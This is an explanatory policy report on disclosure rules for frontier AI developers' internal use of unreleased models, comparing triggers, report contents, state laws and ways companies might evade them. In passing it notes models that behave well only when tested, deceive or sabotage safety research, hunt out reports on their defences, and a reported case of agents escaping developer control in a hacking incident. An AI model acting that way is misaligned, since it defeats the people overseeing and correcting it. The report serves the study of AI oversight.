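To keep to the delay, Anthropic has to decide which models are new, when the 14 days begin, and whether a project is capabilities research or something else, such as safety research. A law triggered by privileged use would require similar decisions. Anthropic evidently thinks it can make them, but it announced the policy only on 30 November, so there is no record yet of how it handles hard cases. A pause like this could also help a regulator, because if a report were due on the first day, officials would have two weeks to read it before the company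 used the model for capabilities research.

### Large changes

A developer can make an old model more dangerous by training it further, removing its safeguards or giving it access to new systems. Anthropic has proposed a transparency standard that partly addresses this. Companies would publish a system card when they deploy a new model and when they add "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one.

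Delaney and colleagues offer a more detailed test for internal models. A developer starts by asking whether a system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes bad goals harder to rule out. One example is a model that reasons in strings of numbers people cannot read. A single new tool, a bug fix or an edit to the model's standing instructions would not normally be enough.

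If the system poses a higher risk, the developer checks its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that using the system is acceptably safe. A new system with no safety case needs one. If a change has seriously undermined an existing safety case, the developer sends the regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days. If it affects only part of the argument, the developer sends a shorter update on that part by the same deadline. A serious and unexpected incident would also require a new safety case.

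A weakness of the test is that it compares an internal system with the developer's own products. The riskier those products are, the riskier an internal system can become before the developer has to report it, unless the law already requires a report.

Charnock and colleagues would also require a developer to report whenever its internal use changes significantly, but they leave the exact definition of a significant change to future work. They would count new privileged uses even if the existing safety case still covered them. They concede that such changes may be frequent, and that developers might rush the reports or fill them in badly.

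### The calendar

A calendar trigger is the easiest to enforce, since a regulator can see at once that a report is missing. It covers both released and unreleased models. But if reports are quarterly, a developer could introduce a model, use it heavily and replace it before the next report is due. The developer would also have to report even if little had changed, though Delaney and colleagues would let it mostly repeat its earlier safety case and update figures such as those on access and security incidents. They want quarterly reports mainly as a backstop, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

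Periodic reports also avoid some problems with release deadlines. Companies are usually in a hurry to launch a model, so if a launch has to wait for a report, staff will finish the report in time even if the work is poor, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful projects to help. A quarterly report doesn't delay a launch. It can also describe internal research unrelated to the latest release, which Charnock and colleagues think a system card might leave out.

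A regulator relying on periodic reports has to judge a new model partly from evidence about the previous one. This is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the company's safeguards could handle a somewhat more capable model. If automated research made progress much faster, several large jumps in capability could fall between two reports, and reports would have to be more frequent. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers report after a significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

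### One model, with and without a release

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days at a steady rate, using 3 × 10^26 operations in total, and its quarterly reports on internal use are due on days 40, 130 and 220.

- **Day 1:** training begins.
- **Day 20:** the total passes 10^26 operations.
- **Day 65:** tests show that the model can find and exploit software flaws as well as a specialist can.
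- **Day 70:** the company gives the model to 50 researchers, who use it to search internal documents and write up meetings.
- **Day 85:** the company allows the model to start training runs by itself.
- **Day 120:** the company releases the model to customers.

The last column of the table assumes that the company keeps using the model but never releases it.

| Trigger | Released on day 120 | Never released |
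|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Day 1 if planned operations count, otherwise day 20 | Day 1 or day 20 |
| Measured capability | Day 65 | Day 65 |
| First working use | Day 70 | Day 70 |
| Privileged tasks | Day 85 | Day 85 |
| Large change | Days 70 and 85 | Days 70 and 85 |
| Calendar | Day 130 | Day 130, then every 90 days |
| Release | Day 120 | Never |

The model's first working use comes on day 70, 50 days before release, and its first training runs come 35 days before that first use. In this example, reports due on fixed dates do worse than a report triggered by release. The report due on day 40 could leave the model out because nobody was using it yet, so officials might first read about it on day 130, ten days after customers got it. If a report had been due on day 75, officials would have learned of the model five days after researchers began using it. If the model were never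 released, a release trigger would produce no report, so even the late report on day 130 would be a large improvement.

These are the dates when each duty begins, but the report may come later. Under Delaney and colleagues' standard, the researchers' access on day 70 would require a comprehensive report by day 84. If permission to start training runs then undermined the safety case, an update would be due by day 99. ARI's blueprint would require a filing within four business days after the company discovered a material change in how far it had automated its research. If the permission counted as such a change and the company recognised it on day 85, the filing would be due by day 91, barring public holidays.

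The date when privileged tasks would trigger disclosure is less certain than it looks. If one of the 50 researchers had asked the model to debug an experiment on day 72, the duty to disclose would have begun that day, 13 days sooner than it did, and the people in charge of reporting might not have noticed.

If the company instead abandoned the model on day 68, after seeing the test results, only the compute and capability triggers would have produced a report. That report would be valuable if someone had stolen the weights, but otherwise it would describe a model that nobody was going to use.

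### What the reports would contain

An early report is of little use to officials unless it contains specific information. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories, and for each category they describe the harm that disclosure could do and a way to limit it.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would report | Possible harm from disclosure | Proposed way to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
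| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on AI research benchmarks, and their share of the computing power used to run models internally | Rivals learn the company's research strategy or hear of a new model early | Delay publication, give summary figures, or tell only regulators |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of the training pipeline's changes a human expert reviews | Rivals copy the company's methods, or the public is alarmed | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
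| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models, and how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers learn where the safeguards are weak | Redact the public version and transfer the rest securely |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | The company is embarrassed and examines itself less closely | Keep outside reviews confidential |

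Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies that find the full list too demanding start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and how much human experts review changes to the training pipeline. Companies already disclose some of this. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

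Delaney and colleagues want a developer to report facts and also explain why its internal use adds no meaningful danger beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to fail first, as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity would have to be backed by regular attempts to break the company's controls. The researchers think motive will matter most in the long run, but motive is hard to measure because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

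Their standard also requires developers to present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. The measures they suggest include the share of programming tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can solve, and spending on AI researchers' salaries compared with spending on running models for the same work. A regulator would learn more about automation from these figures than from a public benchmark, because the figures come from the systems the model works on.

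In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework on this subject. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), it would give the federal government a closer view of how AI is used to build new models. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) reports that major developers would have to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models.

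The group's August blueprint had already described a duty of this kind in detail. It borrows from US securities law, under which listed companies file financial reports every quarter and announce major events within days. AI developers would likewise file quarterly reports on the automation of their research, with a further filing after any material change. ARI gives three reasons for treating automated research separately from other risks:

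- It could speed up progress in every dangerous field at once, and so outrun the regulator's own reviews.
- Human oversight weakens as automation grows, so the rules need to be in place early.
- Researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate out of control or stall, and the evidence sits inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

The filings would be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. Developers would also report what share of the AI's output a human examines, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. A reviewer who approves hundreds of changes an hour probably does not have enough time.

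ARI would keep most of this confidential and publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would combine the companies' records into periodic public reports on the state of automation. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. The blueprint defines deployment to include internal use, so its safety standards and government examinations would also apply to unreleased models. Congress would have to renew the system after nine years.

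### The case for keeping release as the main trigger

A state can fine a developer for missing a deadline, so the developer needs to know when the reporting period starts. Release usually gives both sides a date they can prove, although the dispute over Mythos Preview shows that it can also be unclear. A phrase such as "significant change" is much harder to apply. Making the report confidential does not help, because the developer still has to work out whether it must file one. A fixed calendar does help, but it causes the delays in the example above. First working use could be nearly as definite as release if the law defined which people and activities counted.

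Reporting on internal models also takes money and staff time. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, a developer could reuse test results and other material from its system cards. Delaney and colleagues would similarly accept recent evaluations that are still valid. A company that never releases anything would save the least, since it may have no system cards to reuse, and it is also the kind of company that a release trigger misses entirely. A spending threshold like ARI's would at least limit the cost to developers that can afford it.

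Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. A report on an internal model could reveal to rivals a new training run months before the launch, or how the company divides its computing power between research and customers. Delayed publication works well for information that loses its value at launch, such as which family a model belongs to. Companies can file longer-lasting secrets confidentially if the law exempts the filings from public-records requests, as California's law does and ARI's proposal would.

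Neither method removes every commercial risk. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company shifted much more computing power to internal research, rivals who found out might speed up their own. A summary figure could reveal that shift even without the details. Confidentiality also prevents independent researchers from pointing out errors in a report, because they never see it. Charnock and colleagues accept this drawback for sensitive details but still want a general public report.

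Disclosure can also weaken security, and Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of a report. They propose putting details of a company's defences against its own employees in a confidential annex that the public can't see. But the regulator would then hold descriptions of several companies' weak points in one place, an attractive target for spies. ARI would require security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings. It may be safer for inspectors to read the most dangerous details at the company and take no copies.

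A disclosure rule triggered by release also leaves researchers free to experiment without telling the state. The Free Software Foundation defended a similar freedom for people who modify programs privately. This freedom matters for AI because safety research often requires experiments that look dangerous, such as tests on helpful-only models, and a duty to report every one could discourage the work. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to publish what they find.

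A law can avoid much of this by asking for reports after the fact instead of requiring permission, and by exempting short experiments that nobody relies on for other work. ARI's protection for truthful disclosures would help too. But exempting all research would also exempt the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which most of these proposals are meant to reveal. Confidentiality can protect what a company discovers through that work, but the company would still have to tell the government that it is doing the work.

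Tying disclosure to release also rewards companies for keeping models to themselves. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since customers might include competitors. If disclosure began only with release, a developer that withheld its best research model for commercial reasons would also avoid having to describe it.

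## How could a developer avoid a use-based rule, and who would notice?

A developer could not escape a use-based rule simply by keeping its model in-house, but it could argue that the rule did not cover a particular use, or comply while telling officials very little. Companies did both with open-source licences. Some of their methods would not work against a statute, but others might work better.

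### Where the comparison with licences fails

Google can refuse AGPL software, and Amazon could offer its own substitute for MongoDB's database, but an AI developer cannot refuse a statute, pay the state for different terms or choose last year's version of the law. A statute also binds the company that made the model, whereas Apple's licence never bound Apple. A developer can come closest to refusing a statute by staying below its compute or revenue threshold, or by working where it does not apply.

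Copyright protects programs in most countries, so a licence's conditions apply almost everywhere the code is used, but a state law usually applies only where there is some connection to the state.

Enforcement also differs. A copyright holder has to find evidence, pay lawyers and sue. A state can investigate at public expense and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, before it can prove anything. However, a program may have many copyright holders, any of whom might sue. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, creates no right for private parties to sue over violations, even if the attorney general does nothing.

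Licences serve the people who use a program, while frontier-AI laws are meant to protect the public. The Free Software Foundation defended private changes as part of users' freedom, but that defence is weaker for a model that can harm people who never use it. Software users can also check what they receive more easily than officials can. The Software Freedom Conservancy could try to compile Vizio's source code and see that it did not work, but an official can't test a summary of a risk assessment that way.

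A developer has a risk assessment to hand over only if it carries one out, unlike a company that modifies a program, which already has the source code.

| How companies avoided licence duties | Could a developer do the same under a use-based statute? |
|---|---|
| Refused the code, bought an exception or used a substitute | Mostly no, unless it stays below a threshold or outside the state's reach |
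| Stayed outside the trigger | Yes, if the law defines use loosely |
| Complied in form | Yes, and more easily if the developer writes its own criteria |
| Broke the rule out of sight | Yes, but the state has stronger powers to investigate and punish |

The examples of avoidance here are hypothetical, apart from the disputes over OpenAI's frameworks described below. There is no public evidence that a developer has used these methods to escape a duty on internal use.

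### Calling working use research or evaluation

A developer could let its engineers use an unreleased model for four months to fix real bugs. It could record every bug as a test case and call the whole period an evaluation.

The state laws give this argument some support because they require summaries of assessments of risk from "internal use" without defining the term. New York's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately. A developer could therefore argue that testing belongs to development, so an assessment of its risks is not an assessment of internal use. But a model can be tested and used at the same time. If the company ships the model's bug fixes, its staff are relying on the model's work, whatever the company calls the project.

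Genuine evaluations can look like ordinary use. Before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to staff, testers replayed a week of real requests from coding agents. This was still an evaluation because nobody needed the answers for their work.

Kwon and Casper suggest that a duty could depend on what a system does rather than on what its developer calls it. Relevant criteria would include whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The four-month "evaluation" would meet the first criterion. But officials would still have to find out how engineers used the model, and most of that information would come from the company.

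They also describe a more mechanical rule, under which a developer's duties would begin once it had used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This would be harder to manipulate, and it would limit how long a valuable model could run before the developer had to comply. But a long, harmless evaluation could exceed the threshold, while a short, dangerous project might not. A law could instead have officials presume that a model over the threshold is in use unless the developer shows otherwise.

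A developer could also avoid a use-based rule without trying to. A researcher might try a model on one experiment, then on ten, and eventually be unable to work without it. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment when such a model becomes operational.

### Treating many small changes as immaterial

A developer that must report a "material" change could avoid reporting a large improvement by dividing it into small ones. How well this works depends heavily on what the company compares each version with.

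Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts on a hacking test, and the developer must report any gain of at least five percentage points. The developer makes ten changes that each add two points. If it compares each version with the one before, it never has to report, even though the success rate reaches 60%. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it must report after the third, sixth and ninth changes.

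The state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. Kwon and Casper object that this lets the developer define a material change for itself. Even a strict definition would not produce a report on a model that stayed inside the company, because New York's text ties this explanation to transparency reports, which a developer owes only when it deploys a model. The state might not learn of the change until the next regular summary.

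The EU's Code of Practice deals with changes to a model more directly. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code's examples include access to more tools and more computing power at run time. But a signatory must reassess the model only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has materially undermined its earlier justification. A developer that looked at each change separately might never reach that conclusion.

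A company might also assess one internal model and then adapt copies for its security, research and finance teams. Each copy could become more capable in a different way, and no customers would be pressing the company to keep the copies stable.

### Moving the work to an affiliate, a contractor or another place

A developer might lend its unreleased model to a sister company and argue that the sister company's work is not the developer's own internal use. Under the state laws, making this argument could oblige the developer to publish a transparency report, because giving the model to a third party counts as deploying it. If the sister company is not a third party, its use looks internal and belongs in the confidential summaries. The developer would escape both duties only if it persuaded a court that the sister company's use was neither internal nor by a third party.

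New York's text makes this harder by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that jointly train and use a model might therefore count as one developer.

A developer has a better chance of avoiding the rule through the exception for outsiders whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A contractor could spend most of its time testing a model and the rest using it to write software for the developer. This might not count as deployment, and the developer could also claim that the contractor's work was not internal use. The exception fits less well if the contractor uses the model to design a successor to the model, because the text refers to developing "the frontier model" that the contractor received.

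New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption covers a university's own activities, so a developer that ran a joint project with a university would keep its duties.

Moving work to another state would help only if that state had no similar law and the developer could cut its ties with the first state. A San Francisco company that closed its New York office would still have to comply with California's SB 53. Moving the model and its researchers abroad might achieve more, but it would be expensive, and the legal result would be uncertain if the company kept selling AI products in California.

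### Writing vague criteria: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little or be vague. A dispute over an OpenAI model in February 2026 shows that people can disagree about what such a promise means.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, early that month. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place before release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

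OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, the company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

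The Midas Project countered that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model, so readers of the framework could not have known beforehand which rule the company would apply. That alone does not prove a violation. OpenAI changed nothing if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant. If it was a material change, SB 53 gave the company 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. A finding that the original text required the safeguards when OpenAI released the model would be a more serious problem for the company.

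The dispute has not been publicly resolved. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and California has announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not give any of these tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied, and that the new framework explained how its existing practices met regulatory requirements.

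OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer, when it deploys a model, to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework, so not publishing the tiers could still be a violation. The May framework's specific wording made the omission easy to spot. This helps the public, but it also gives other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

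Both disputes involved released models. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's framework with the safety reports it published, which they could not have done if the models had stayed inside the company.

### Assessing less so that there is less to summarise

The state laws require a large developer to send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no such assessment could argue that it doesn't have to send a summary.

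A developer's framework might prevent it from avoiding the rule, because the developer has to follow the framework. Skipping an assessment is a violation if the framework requires one before staff get each new model, but the developer has much more room to skip it if the framework requires assessments "where appropriate".

Suppose one developer runs twelve assessments in three months and finds three serious problems, while another runs only one and finds none. The first developer's summary will look more alarming, even though its managers know far more about their models. Officials could draw the wrong conclusion unless they also know how much each developer tested.

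A ban on false statements would not solve this, because the second developer's summary could be true. New York also protects good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that looked only briefly for problems might sincerely report that it knew of none.

New York could address the problem without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the office that runs it adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office might, for example, ask for a list of the tests behind each summary. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying evaluation data and setting criteria for an adequate assessment.

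### The regulator's circular problem

Regulators normally establish that a law covers a company's activity before they demand information, check compliance and punish violations. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal AI models. To know whether a model is covered, a regulator needs facts such as the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model.

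The problem is clearest in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy could make demands only of companies it already knew about. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal model for years undetected, unless an employee reported it or the company released it.

The problem is smaller under the state laws because their main duties attach to the developer, and officials can hardly overlook OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of these companies sends no summary, the office can ask why. The state is more likely to miss a little-known research company, or one model at a well-known company that has reported on other models.

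Even a developer may not know what its models are doing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the July attack. A duty to report would not have helped before then, because the people responsible for reporting did not know about the loss of control.

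### Who could find out

Suppose a large developer lets 200 engineers in California, New York and Illinois use an unreleased model for their daily work, but calls the project an evaluation and leaves it out of its summaries. The table shows how officials might find out.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Where the law provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer's identity, owners and contact people | The model and how staff use it | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
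| Whistleblower protection | What staff actually do with the model | Facts that employees do not recognise as important or are afraid to report | California, and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Independent audit | A difference between the company's framework and its practice | Dangers that the framework does not address | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Access to records | Access logs, test results and internal messages | Records that investigators do not know to request | The EU, for models and systems its AI Act covers; California's attorney general can also use subpoenas |
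| Sharing between governments | Differences between the developer's reports to different states | A model that the developer reports to nobody | New York, for incident reports and internal-use summaries; California, for incident and whistleblower reports |

A rival or journalist could notice that a developer was missing from New York's public list of registered developers. But a developer could register honestly and say nothing about a model it uses only internally. Its registration would still give the state office a named person to question.

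Any of the 200 engineers could expose the false label, but most might not qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53. Kwon and Casper note that this protection applies to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who only used the model probably would not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employment laws might still protect the engineer.

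Large developers in California must also let covered employees report problems anonymously through an internal channel, and update them monthly on the investigation. The channel helps if managers do not know about the problem, but much less if they chose the label themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes similar protections and internal channels in Illinois. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's RAISE Act.

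Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the offices in California and New York. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces the California provision. An engineer could report incidents the same way, but secret use of a model is not in itself a critical safety incident.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls Illinois's annual audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. If the framework promised a risk review before staff used any new model, the auditor could discover that the developer had skipped one. But a developer that promised only "appropriate" reviews might still pass after skipping one.

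The auditor would also have to look in the right place. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide audits into three levels:

- A model-level audit tests a model's behaviour and abilities. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it soon goes out of date and may be impractical for an unreleased model that changes quickly.
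- A system-level audit checks the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, logs and monitoring.
- A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, who can overrule them and how staff raise concerns.

A system-level audit would be most likely to expose the hidden project. An auditor could compare the access logs with the list of models the company had assessed, and ask why 200 engineers were using one not on the list. Ordinary security auditors have many of the necessary skills.

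An outside auditor who can read everything could leak it. Gomez and colleagues discuss giving auditors different levels of access, or letting them work only in a secure "clean room". In-house auditors reduce the security risk, but they are less clearly independent. When Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025, outside checks still largely left out the risks of using models internally before release. METR's 2026 work inside several companies has begun to change that, but it depended on the companies' consent.

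California may eventually use auditors more. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 create a state-recognised framework for AI audits, including independent verification organisations, although SB 53 still requires no audit. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws.

If states shared the summaries they receive, officials could compare them and see that a developer had described the same project to New York as working use and to California as an evaluation. Sharing might go only from New York to California, because California's sharing provision does not mention these summaries. The copies New York sends would remain exempt from New York's public-records law. If the developer gave every state the same incomplete account, comparing the summaries would not reveal what it had left out.

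Investigators with full access to a developer's logs could establish who used the model, when and for what. New York requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but that requirement doesn't cover logs of internal use. Kwon and Casper suggest that developers keep auditable records of system changes, evaluations and incidents. Without a duty to keep logs, the evidence might no longer exist when an investigator asked for it.

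A legal power to demand records does not guarantee a full answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

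According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state began asking only after the July breach had become public. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Like the Federal Trade Commission, the state is relying on general laws that do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

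Once officials prove a violation, the penalty has to matter to the developer. Kwon and Casper list fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. A large fine or personal liability for executives would give a company that never releases its models a stronger reason to tell the truth than a release ban would.
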